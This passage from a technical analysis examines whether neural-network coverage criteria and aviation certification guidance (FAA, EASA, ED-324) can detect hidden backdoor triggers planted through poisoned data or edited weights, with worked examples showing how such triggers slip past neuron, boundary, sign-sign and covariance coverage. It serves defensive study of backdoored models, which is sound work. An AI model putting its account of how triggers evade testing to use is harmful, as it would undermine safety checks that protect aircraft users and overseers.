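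The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began at level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its trial case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its advice. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics on which it expects developers to provide evidence, and these do not include structural coverage: the model's precision, its behaviour, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data.

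The FAA's distinction between intended and unintended behaviour fits hidden triggers poorly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA uses "intended behaviour" to mean the model's output for inputs within the conditions it was designed for, and "unintended behaviour" to mean its output for inputs outside them. A stop sign with a Post-it on it is an ordinary sight on a road. If the design conditions include such signs, the planted response to one would count as intended behaviour. Testing against the precision requirement would reveal the error only if the test data contained such a sign.

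The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the code and the model separately in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. EASA expects developers to follow the existing rules for aviation software when they write the code that runs the finished model. That code therefore needs structural coverage wherever its assurance level requires it, and a single input may achieve most of that coverage.

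EASA asks developers to confirm at the end that their verification of the model was complete, partly to support confidence that there is no unintended behaviour. For this step, it lists coverage of requirements and operating conditions, not of neurons or weights. Developers should check that they have verified every requirement, and should evaluate performance across all pairs of the parameters that define the operating conditions. If those parameters include weather and time of day, the tests would have to combine fog with both night and daylight.

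This kind of coverage could show that a model had never been given images of snow, which no measure of code coverage would reveal. It is unlikely to expose a hidden trigger, because the developers choose which operating conditions to cover and the attacker can choose something else, such as a yellow sticker, that few people would list.

EASA also asks for adversarial test cases, which are inputs that don't come from the requirements but might disrupt the model. It suggests that mathematical search methods could find some of them, but notes that these methods currently seem limited to local evaluations. A search confined to small changes around one photograph would miss a sticker that changes many pixels completely.

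EASA comes closest to the old treatment of unexplained code in its guidance on ready-made models that a developer buys or downloads. Under this guidance, the developer should analyse which of the model's functions the new system doesn't use and prepare to deactivate them. That works for functions that somebody has documented or can identify, but a planted response won't be listed among them.

EASA (2026) has released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comment, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency's first proposed AI regulations were awaiting responses to public comments.

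An international standard for machine learning in aviation is also late. Two standards organisations, EUROCAE and SAE International, are preparing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The release also leaves DO-178C unchanged for the software that runs the model, so developers at levels C and D have to show statement coverage at most.

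EUROCAE opened a draft of the standard to public comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The group is also drafting a separate report on information security, the field that deals with deliberate tampering.

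## Coverage measured one neuron at a time

Researchers have measured neuron coverage since 2017, though aviation authorities don't ask for it. The earliest measures treat each neuron separately, as statement coverage does with each statement in a program. They differ in what a neuron has to do to count as covered.

### Neuron coverage

Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T the test suite, and a(n, x) the activation of neuron n on test x. The tester chooses a threshold t. Neuron coverage (NC), which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore, is

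NC = |{n in N : a(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. Pei and colleagues' printed formula has "for all x" instead, but their text describes the version above. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also defines it this way, with one requirement for each hidden neuron that a single test can meet.

Each neuron is therefore one test obligation. NC needs a threshold but no reference data. A full score means every neuron exceeded the threshold at least once, though not necessarily in the same test.

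Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a neuron that misses the threshold can still affect the prediction. It therefore isn't idle in the way an unexecuted statement is. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 counts as uncovered but still passes the 0.5 on to the next layer.

The score also depends on what counts as a neuron. Image networks apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions, and a tester can count the filter as one neuron or count each position as a separate neuron. Pei and colleagues count 52 neurons in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. Counting every position would give several thousand. Suppose a filter reacts only to a bright corner, with an activation of 1.1 at one position and zero at 575 others. If the tester counts the filter once and averages over the positions, its activation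 is about 0.002, which would fall below almost any threshold above zero.

### How DeepXplore searches for tests

Pei and colleagues also wanted to generate tests that expose errors without anyone labeling the inputs. They took several models trained for the same task and checked their outputs against each other. If two models classify an image as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong.

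The search relies on gradients, which measure how much a network's output changes when some number in the calculation changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

1. Take an unlabelled image that all the models put in the same class c.
2. Choose one model, j, at random.
3. In each model, choose a neuron that no test has activated so far.
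4. Calculate how to change the pixels so as to increase Σ F_i(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · (activations of the chosen neurons). Here F_i(x)[c] is the probability that model i gives to class c, and the sum runs over all the models except j.
5. Change the image by a small step in that direction, within limits that keep it realistic.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until model j disagrees with the others. Save the image, record which neurons it activated, and start again with another image until coverage reaches the target.

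The first two terms push model j's prediction away from class c while keeping the other models' predictions at c. The last term pushes unused neurons above the threshold. The tester sets λ1 and λ2 to weight these goals.

For images, Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change: making the whole picture lighter or darker, altering one rectangle, and adding several tiny black rectangles that resemble dirt on a lens. For Android apps, they let the search only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app would keep working.

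DeepXplore ran its search on 15 models with a total of 132,057 neurons, starting from 2,000 inputs per model. It found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per model that caused a disagreement, taking less than a second on average to find each one. In one case, a driving model correctly turned left on the original picture but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. This was an impressive result in 2017, when formal verification worked only on much smaller networks.

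It is less clear how much of this success came from neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues ran the digit search with and without the coverage term, three times each. With the term, NC was only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher, and the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The images it found differed 7% to 30% more from their starting images. Pei and colleagues interpret this as greater diversity, which matters because thousands of nearly identical images may expose only one error. But they measured each image's distance from its starting image, not how much the errors differed from each other.

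One experiment by Pei and colleagues is close to the problem of hidden triggers. They trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. They then used DeepXplore to generate images that the first model classified as 9 and the second as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. However, they had a clean model for comparison, and the mislabelled images were ordinary nines, so the search didn't have to discover a trigger.

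A second model could also serve as an oracle for a trigger, as long as it doesn't contain the same one. If all the models learned from the same poisoned data, they could all make the same mistake, and DeepXplore would find no disagreement. The search would also have to produce the trigger. Adding black rectangles can't produce the bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used, because it only darkens pixels. Altering a single rectangle could produce it if the search put the rectangle in that corner.

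Gradients may not help the search find an input that activates the neuron. On a clean image, the invented neuron with the bias of −3 has a sum of about −2.9 and an activation of zero. Brightening the corner pixel slightly raises the sum to −2.8, but the activation is still zero. The gradient of the activation is therefore zero, so the search can't use it to discover that brightening the corner further would eventually activate the neuron. A tester could avoid this problem by using the gradient of the sum before ReLU.

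### Measures based on an activation profile

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object to using one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons have large activations that hardly vary, and others have small ones that vary a lot. A threshold of 0.75 may be easy for one neuron to exceed and unreachable for another.

They also criticise the way Pei and colleagues rescale activations before applying the threshold. For each image, the lowest activation in a layer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a layer's activations run from 0 to 0.2, an activation of 0.2 becomes 1 and its neuron counts as covered. If another image makes them run from 0 to 10, the same activation becomes 0.02 and the neuron doesn't count.

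Ma and colleagues instead record an activation profile, which consists of the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data, low(n) and high(n). For k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), they divide the range between these limits into k equal slices and count how many the tests reach:

KMNC = (number of slices reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|).

Two other measures count activations outside the profile. Let U be the set of neurons that exceed high(n) on at least one test, and L the set of those that fall below low(n) on at least one test. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) are

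NBC = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC = |U| / |N|.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) uses neither a threshold nor a profile. It compares the neurons in a layer with each other:

TKNC = |{n in N : n is among the k most active neurons in its layer for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

| Measure | One obligation | Reference data | A full score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | A neuron exceeds the threshold | None | Every neuron did so at least once |
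| KMNC | An activation falls in one slice of a neuron's range | Profile | The tests reached every part of every neuron's profiled range |
| NBC | A neuron goes beyond one of its two limits | Profile | Every neuron went both above and below anything in the profile |
| SNAC | A neuron goes above its upper limit | Profile | Every neuron went above anything in the profile |
| TKNC | A neuron is among the k most active in its layer | None | Every neuron was among the k most active at least once |

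These definitions vary between publications. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines boundary coverage using only the upper limit, which makes it the same as SNAC here. In that survey, a neuron is multisection-covered only if the tests reach all its slices, so a neuron with 999 of 1,000 slices reached would not be covered.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations of most active neurons across all layers that the tests produce. They report this as a count rather than a percentage. In two large image classifiers, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns, so almost every image had its own pattern. An ordinary new image would probably add another, as with the on-off patterns of ReLU neurons.

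### A calculation by hand

Suppose a layer consists of three ReLU neurons. On the training data, the activations of A ranged from 0 to 4, those of B from 0 to 2 and those of C from 0 to 1. Four tests give these activations:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0, all three neurons are covered, so NC is 100%. With a threshold of 0.75, C is no longer covered and NC is 67%. With a threshold of 2, only A is covered and NC is 33%.

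For KMNC with k = 4, A's slices are 1 wide. The activations 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 reach the first, second and fourth slices, while 4.6 lies outside the profile and doesn't count. The tests also reach the first three of B's slices, which are 0.5 wide, and the first two of C's, which are 0.25 wide. In total, the tests reach 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of the 12 slices, or 67%.

Only A exceeds its upper limit, in test 4, so SNAC is 1/3, or 33%. NBC is 1/6, or 17%. No neuron can fall below its lower limit, because that limit is 0 and ReLU never outputs a negative number, so NBC can't exceed 50% in this layer. Ma and colleagues suggest the same cause for their finding that SNAC was usually higher than NBC.

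A is the most active neuron in every test, so top-1 coverage is 33%. Top-2 coverage is 100%, since C comes second in test 1 and B in test 2.

The same four tests thus score anything from 17% to 100%, depending on the measure and its settings.

### How easily tests reach a high score

At a low threshold, a few inputs can produce high NC. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a few inputs from the training data can bring it to 100%. *TensorFuzz* (2018) cites an experiment in which 25 random images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, gave a digit classifier almost full coverage. Pei and colleagues' search started from nine images and reached 100% on their three digit classifiers in about seven seconds each. They excluded the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives the outputs of the whole previous layer, because some neurons there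 were very hard to activate.

A high threshold leaves neurons uncovered even after a lot of testing. With a threshold of 0.75 and rescaled activations, the full test set of 10,000 images covered 30 of 52 neurons (an NC of 57.7%), 113 of 148 (76.4%) and 224 of 268 (83.6%) in Pei and colleagues' three MNIST classifiers. The smallest network still had 22 uncovered neurons, although it classified more than 98% of the images correctly.

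Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) calculated coverage scores for several networks on their standard test sets in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 classify digits, ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

| Measure | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
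|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 100% | 96.12% | 100% | 67.65% |
| NC, threshold 0.2 | 61.9% | 85.66% | 100% | 67.65% |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 30.95% | 74.03% | 99.16% | 61.76% |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 23.81% | 67.05% | 13.99% | 52.94% |
| KMNC, k = 10 | 95.0% | 90.7% | 98.75% | 62.35% |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 60.23% | 59.10% | 71.16% | 43.54% |
| NBC | 0.87% | 0.58% | 5.55% | 2.01% |
| SNAC | 0.87% | 1.16% | 6.46% | 3.21% |

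The threshold can affect the coverage score more than the network or the tests do. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts ResNet20's coverage from nearly full to 14%, so the network goes from looking far better tested than LeNet-5 to looking far worse. Yuan and colleagues also found that scores were highly sensitive to such settings, and that earlier work gave hardly any guidance on choosing them.

Scores from different studies are not comparable either. At a threshold of 0.75, the MNIST test set covers 57.7% of LeNet-1's neurons according to Pei and colleagues, but 23.81% according to Usman and colleagues. SNAC for LeNet-1 is 38.5% in DeepGauge and 0.87% in the table above. The studies used different trained copies of the network and probably counted its neurons differently.

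A threshold of zero makes it easy to satisfy P1, the premise that the tests exercised every structural element. Usman and colleagues tested another digit classifier on 800 images of a single digit, and its NC at this threshold was already 100%. But if clean images cover every neuron, no neuron is left that only a trigger could exercise. P2 requires such an element, so it would then be false for any trigger in that network.

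If the tester raises the threshold to 0.75, P2 could be true again, because a trigger might activate some neuron more strongly than any clean image does. But P1 then fails in networks that nobody has tampered with, and a neuron that responds to a trigger would be one of many uncovered neurons.

Some of TinyTaxiNet's neurons remain uncovered even at a threshold of zero. Its coverage percentages are consistent with 11 of 34 neurons never activating on 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues give two possible explanations for a neuron that no test covers: the network doesn't need it, or the tests were inadequate. The neuron could also be part of a planted response that the tests didn't trigger.

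KMNC is harder to complete, partly because one test reaches at most one slice of each neuron's range. With 10,000 slices per neuron, 5,000 tests can reach at most half of them. Using these numbers on two large photograph classifiers, Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% for VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50. Even if activations were spread randomly and evenly over each range, the expected score would be only 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39%.

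With 1,000 slices, evenly spread activations would give about 99% coverage, but Ma and colleagues measured 32.2% and 43.0%. Here most of the gap comes from activations clustering in one part of their range. By their count, ResNet-50 has 94,059 neurons, which gives about 940 million slices at the finer setting. About 726 million of these remained uncovered, even though ResNet-50 is a standard model that nobody suspects of containing a trigger.

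Usman and colleagues found that, for LeNet-5, NC and top-k coverage reached their maximum after a tenth of the test set, while KMNC, NBC and SNAC rose more gradually as tests were added. They conclude that the three slower-rising measures may be better indicators of a test suite's quality.

Top-k coverage depends heavily on k. In DeepGauge, LeNet-1 scored 61.5% on the MNIST test set for k = 1, 86.5% for k = 2 and 92.3% for k = 3. By definition, a larger k can never lower the score. But Usman and colleagues report 88.57% for k = 10 and 1.0% for k = 1,000, so they must have calculated something else under the same name.

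Ordinary test images score low on boundary coverage (NBC and SNAC), although *TensorFuzz* argues that such coverage, like NC, is easy to fill with a few examples. The scores stay low because, as Usman and colleagues point out, test images usually resemble the training images that set the limits. A low score is therefore no sign of careless testing, and P1 is practically unattainable if every limit counts as a test obligation.

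*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, lists NBC and SNAC among the few measures with no setting to choose. This is true of the basic definitions, but Ma and colleagues also tried moving the limits outwards by half a standard deviation of each neuron's activations. This lowered NBC from 9.1% to 0.7% for LeNet-4, a slightly larger digit classifier.

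Ma and colleagues found their measures more informative than NC because the measures were sensitive to adversarial examples. When they added 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 test images, SNAC for LeNet-4 rose from 13.5% to as much as 27.7%, depending on the attack, while NC barely changed. Doubling the number of images could account for part of the rise.

### Which data set the limits

KMNC, NBC and SNAC all depend on the data used to build the profile. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that poor training data could distort their results, and they used well-known models whose training data they considered good. A tester looking for a hidden trigger can't assume the training data is good, because the trigger may have come from that data.

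For example, the invented neuron that responds to a bright corner pixel has an activation of 0 for every clean image. For images with the trigger and an average brightness between 0 and 0.5, its activation is between 1.0 and 1.1.

If the tester records the profile on the poisoned training data, the neuron's range is 0 to 1.1. With k = 10, each slice is 0.11 wide. Clean tests reach only the first slice, so KMNC would show nine uncovered slices, including the top one, where all the triggered images fall. The tester could then look up the training images with the highest activations and would find that they all had a bright corner.

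If the tester records the profile on clean data, the neuron's range is 0 to 0. Ma and colleagues' definition doesn't cover a range of zero width, but any sensible treatment would count it as fully covered or leave the neuron out, and either choice removes the gap in KMNC. An obligation under SNAC remains unmet, because no clean test raises the neuron above 0. In Usman and colleagues' LeNet-5, almost 99% of the neurons had an unmet obligation of this kind.

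If the tests include a triggered image, the choice of profile also determines which measure rises. With the clean profile, the image pushes the neuron above its upper limit, so SNAC rises. With the poisoned profile, the same activation is within the range, so SNAC stays the same but KMNC counts one more slice as covered. When Usman and colleagues added triggered images to the test suite for a poisoned digit classifier, both measures rose.

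Recording the profile on the full training data is therefore better for finding a trigger, but the search still isn't easy. Even at k = 10, the standard tests left 5% of the slices in LeNet-1 and 9% in LeNet-5 uncovered. Ordinary neurons often have empty slices near the top of their range, because a few unusual training images set the upper limit. The tester would have to examine those images for each such neuron, and could still miss a trigger that raises many neurons slightly without taking any of them beyond its normal range.

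The full training data is also often unavailable. A developer who trained a model on data from the web still has the poisoned examples and can include them in the profile without knowing which they are. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has to record a profile from their own data, which is presumably clean. The supplier could provide a profile, but one who planted the trigger can leave out the triggered examples.

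## Coverage of neuron pairs, paths and activation distributions

Recording each neuron's activations separately doesn't show when familiar activations occur in a new combination. Sun and colleagues began to address this limitation in 2018 by adapting MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own.

### Conditions and decisions in a network

In Sun and colleagues' version, each neuron is a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. The comparison is reasonable, since those neurons determine its sum before ReLU. They use the sign of that sum in place of true and false, so a neuron is on if its sum is zero or more and off if it is negative.

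Each obligation concerns one condition neuron and one decision neuron, and requires two tests. For sign-sign coverage, both neurons must change sign between the tests, while every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer must keep its sign.

A network can also change its answer without any neuron switching on or off. Sun and colleagues therefore define three more variants, in which a large change in value can take the place of a change of sign:

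| Variant | Condition neuron | Rest of its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Keeps its signs | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Keeps its signs | Keeps its sign, changes a lot in value |
| Value-sign | Keeps its sign, changes a lot in value | Keeps its signs | Changes sign |
| Value-value | Keeps its sign, changes a lot in value | Keeps its signs | Keeps its sign, changes a lot in value |

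The tester decides what "a lot" means. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage. They set no minimum for the condition neuron.

### A pair worked by hand

Sun and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a tiny network that has two inputs, x and y, and no biases. Three neurons in the first hidden layer compute the sums A = 4x + y, B = −2y and C = −x + y. A neuron in the next layer computes the sum D = 2A − 7B + C from their activations.

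| Test (x, y) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1, so activation 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1, so activation 0 | 2 | −1, so activation 0 | −14, so activation 0 |

Between the two tests, A switches off, B stays on (zero counts as on), C stays off and D switches off. The tests therefore meet the sign-sign obligation for A and D, which is supposed to be evidence that A independently affects D.

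The arithmetic doesn't support this. If A alone had dropped to zero, D's sum would have been 0, which still counts as on. If B alone had risen from 0 to 2, D's sum would have been 0.8 − 14 = −13.2, and D would have switched off even with A unchanged, so B caused the whole change. In code, a condition that stays true has the same effect in both tests, but a neuron that stays on can have a very different effect because its activation can change.

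### Producing the pairs of tests

Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 neurons each have one million neuron pairs between them (1,000 × 1,000). Sign-sign coverage therefore has one million obligations and all the variants together have four million, while neuron coverage has only 2,000 for the same neurons.

The main obstacle is that exactly one of the 1,000 condition neurons has to change sign between two images. 10,000 images give almost 50 million pairs to try, but if each neuron independently has a 10% chance of differing in sign between two images, the chance that exactly one differs is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9^999, or about 2 × 10^−44. Even with a 1% chance per neuron, exactly one would differ in only about one pair in 2,300, and it would have to be the neuron being tested.

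Testers can construct the inputs instead. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") alternates between running a program on actual inputs and solving equations to find new ones. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* applies it to networks by using a convenient property of ReLU: as long as every neuron keeps its on or off state, each activation is either zero or equal to its sum, so the whole network reduces to linear equations. For sign-sign coverage, the method works as follows:

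1. Run the network on an input and record which neurons are on.
2. Choose a decision neuron, and among its conditions pick the one whose sum is closest to zero, since it should be the easiest to switch.
3. Write down the requirements for a new input: the condition neuron and the decision neuron switch, while the rest of the condition's layer and all earlier layers keep their states.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the input that meets these requirements and differs least from the first one.
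5. If the new input is valid, add it to the test suite. Continue until the obligations or the computing budget run out.

If step 4 finds nothing, the obligation may still be achievable, because a different on-off pattern in the earlier layers might have allowed it.

The method works on small networks. Sun and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers with a few hundred neurons each and generated test suites that reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Solving for one input took half a second to a second, so a million obligations would take about six to eleven days even if each calculation stayed that quick. For larger networks they switched to a gradient search, which scales better but is not guaranteed to find a suitable input.

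They also tried keeping only the ten strongest connections into each decision neuron, which would reduce the million obligations to 10,000. Coverage and the share of errors found stayed about the same. This is a sensible shortcut for ordinary testing, but it leaves out any planted response that works through many weak connections.

Their test oracle was whether the network gave two nearly identical images different labels. Depending on the network, between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs in the sign-sign suites were adversarial examples of this kind. Networks without a planted trigger also have adversarial examples, so these results don't show that the method would find a trigger.

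The way the solver measures difference also makes a trigger harder to find. It minimises the largest change to any single pixel, so turning one dark corner pixel fully bright, as in BadNets, counts as the largest possible change, as large as repainting the entire image. This measure favours faint changes spread over many pixels, so the search will tend to miss this trigger. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* also allows a tester to count the changed pixels instead, which would suit a one-pixel trigger much better.

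### Scores of standard test sets

Usman and colleagues measured all four variants on the standard test sets of five networks:

| Variant | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 5.77% | 44.17% | 10.62% | 24.66% | 27.60% |
| Sign-value | 63.46% | 35.68% | 8.40% | 51.58% | 28.65% |
| Value-sign | 23.08% | 58.20% | 13.71% | 52.20% | 41.67% |
| Value-value | 100.00% | 67.21% | 15.23% | 99.63% | 46.88% |

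To make the criteria usable on large models, testers can apply them to feature maps instead of single neurons. A feature map is the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. This leaves far fewer obligations to meet. LeNet-1's four coverage scores are consistent with a total of only 52 obligations, which would mean the test images met 3 for sign-sign coverage and all 52 for value-value coverage.

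The 10,000 images, with their 50 million possible pairings, left 49 of 52 sign-sign obligations unmet in a network that nobody had tampered with. On a different digit classifier, 800 test images met no sign-sign obligations, whether the set contained one digit or all ten. Under this criterion, ordinary test images clearly cannot satisfy P1, the premise that the tests exercised every element. Value-value coverage has the opposite problem in LeNet-1, where clean images meet every obligation and leave none that only a trigger would meet.

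Grouping neurons into feature maps also makes the record coarser. Sun and colleagues define a set of neurons as changing sign only if every neuron in it does. If a bright corner pixel switches on one position in a map and leaves hundreds of others unchanged, the map has not changed sign.

Like neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage reveals neurons that no test switches on, because such a neuron can't change sign and every obligation that involves it stays unmet. The invented neuron with the bias of −3 would therefore still show up, though among a great many harmless gaps. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their comparison because they found it computationally infeasible on modern networks. They add that it was designed for ReLU, while many newer networks use other activation functions.

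### Why a neuron does not give away the key

For the planted branch in the altitude display, MC/DC forced the tester to switch on all 20 flags and so use the attacker's key.

Because a neuron adds up its inputs, it can activate even when some of them are missing. Suppose neuron D receives input from 20 neurons, t1 to t20, each of which has an activation of 1 when one part of a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. D also receives input from g, a neuron that responds to thick pen strokes. The weights are 1 for each trigger neuron and 2 for g, and the bias is −10. When the complete trigger appears on an image without thick strokes, D has an activation of 20 − 10 = 10, which we assume is enough to produce the attacker's label.

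A tester who has never heard of the trigger can cover every pair as follows:

- An image with g at 4.75 and no trigger parts gives a sum of 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, so D is off.
- Adding the first trigger part raises the sum to 0.5, so D switches on. Only t1 and D have changed sign, which meets the obligation for that pair.
- Nineteen more tests do the same for t2 to t20.
- A last test with t1 on and g off gives a sum of −9. Compared with the second test, it shows the effect of g.

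These 22 tests achieve full sign-sign coverage of D's conditions without revealing anything wrong. None of them contains more than one of the 20 trigger parts, and D's activation never exceeds 0.5, compared with 10 for the real trigger. The value-based variants have the same weakness, because stronger pen strokes can double D's sum or multiply it by five without adding trigger parts.

A neuron can behave like a strict "and". If D had a bias of −19.5 and no connection to g, and the trigger neurons could never exceed 1, D would switch on only when all 20 parts were present. Sign-sign coverage would then require a test containing the key, and the linear programming step would search for the input that the attacker wants to hide. But ReLU activations have no built-in upper limit, so one strong signal can often make up for several missing ones. An attacker who edits weights by hand can also deliberately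 give D an ordinary input like g.

Sign-sign coverage checks only that a condition neuron and a neuron one layer later change together, so a test can satisfy it even if later layers cancel the change. This is a further loss, similar to the one Gay and colleagues found in programs that split a decision into several statements.

### Counting combinations directly

A more direct approach is to require tests to cover combinations of activations. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) proposes a criterion for groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. For each pair of neurons in a group, the tests must produce all four combinations of on and off. Ten random inputs covered 8.9% of the required combinations. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each contain 499.5 million such groups.

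This criterion could register a trigger that switches on two neurons that clean inputs never switch on together. It can miss larger combinations. Suppose that three neurons each respond to a different part of a trigger, and four tests give these states:

| Test | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

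Every pair of these neurons has now appeared in all four on/off combinations, but all three have never been on together. Guo and colleagues describe the DeepCT criterion, which lets the tester choose larger groups within a layer. Larger groups help only if they are as large as the combination the trigger uses. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 3.4 × 10^41 groups of 20, far too many to test.

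### Surprise, paths, causes and covariance

Later criteria avoid such lists by summarising many activations in a few numbers. These numbers can reflect a new combination that nobody listed in advance, but the summary can also obscure it.

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. Guo and colleagues list several ways to calculate it, including likelihood estimates and distance measures. To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses a maximum surprise value, divides the range below it into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that the tests reach. Surprise can increase when familiar activations occur in a new combination. For example, if two neurons were each active during training but never together, an input that activates both is some distance from every training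 example. Surprise coverage may still not change, because a smudged but harmless image might already have filled the same bucket. *TensorFuzz* avoids this by counting a new cluster whenever an input's activations are far enough from all earlier ones, although the count has no natural maximum. With either method, poisoned reference data can make the combination of activations that a trigger produces look familiar.

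Neuron path coverage tracks the neurons that contribute most to a decision. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) works backwards from the output, dividing the predicted class's score among the neurons in each layer. It keeps the largest contributors in each layer until they account for a chosen share of the score, and these neurons form the input's critical decision path. In one digit classifier, the paths contained about 13% of the neurons on average. Setting those neurons to zero changed 95.8% of the predictions, while setting all the others to zero changed only 1.9%, which is good evidence that the paths matter to the decision.

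Xie and colleagues then sort the training paths of each class into k clusters and merge each cluster into one typical path. For a new input, they compare its path with the typical paths of the predicted class. In each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons that both paths contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into m buckets and calculate

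SNPC = (number of buckets reached) / (n × k × L × m),

where n is the number of classes and L the number of layers in a path. A second version, ANPC, uses the same formula but measures the distance between activations along the typical path, comparing the new input with the most similar training example in the cluster. A 3 that a trigger turns into a 7 might well reach its label along a path unlike that of any ordinary 7, and SNPC could register this as an unusually low similarity. It would miss a trigger that makes the usual neurons critical but changes how active they are. ANPC might register that change. In both versions, however, an odd clean image can fill the bucket first.

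Ji and colleagues proposed causality-aware coverage in 2023. According to Guo and colleagues, it uses the network's activations to infer a graph in which an edge means that one neuron causally affects another. It then compares this graph with a reference graph and checks which edges the tests can show to be false. A new combination of activations could register if it contradicted one of these relationships, such as two neurons otherwise having no effect on each other. A trigger that contradicts none of them would not register, and a single triggered input among thousands of clean ones would probably have little effect on a graph inferred from all the inputs.

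Yuan and colleagues base their criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), on how activations vary across the whole test suite. The covariance of two neurons i and j is

cov(i, j) = E[(a_i − E[a_i]) × (a_j − E[a_j])],

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and E means the average over the tests. It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a network whose layer l has m_l neurons,

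NLC = Σ_l (1 / m_l²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|,

where i and j run over the neurons of layer l. NLC needs no threshold, and Yuan and colleagues show that it can respond where simpler measures don't. In an example with two neurons, a few unusual points within the normal range of both raised the sum of covariances from 13.2 to 13.4. Boundary coverage would have ignored them.

NLC responds unreliably to new combinations of neuron outputs. Suppose that two neurons output either 0 or 1. In eight tests both are at 0, in one test only the first is at 1, and in one only the second is. NLC for this layer is 0.05. An eleventh test with both neurons at 1, which is a new combination, raises it to 0.10. If the eleventh test instead repeats the case where only the first neuron is at 1, NLC still rises, to 0.07.

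NLC can fall when a test is added. Four tests, two with only the first neuron at 1 and two with only the second at 1, give an NLC of 0.25, because the formula ignores the minus sign of a negative covariance. Adding a fifth test with both neurons at 1 lowers NLC to 0.20, even though a tester would want to know about that combination. Yuan and colleagues count only increases, so their score would stay at 0.25. Counting only increases can also make a score depend on the order of the tests. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for a related criterion, NLC+.

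NLC also has no maximum. It can rank two test suites, but it doesn't produce a list of unmet obligations to investigate, and no score would establish P1.

### Criteria for transformers

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. Today's language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate attention weights that set how much each token draws on each of the others. Every neuron produces a separate activation for each token. Ren and colleagues describe a neuron as covered if any of its outputs exceeds the threshold, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives each neuron 1,000 chances to be covered.

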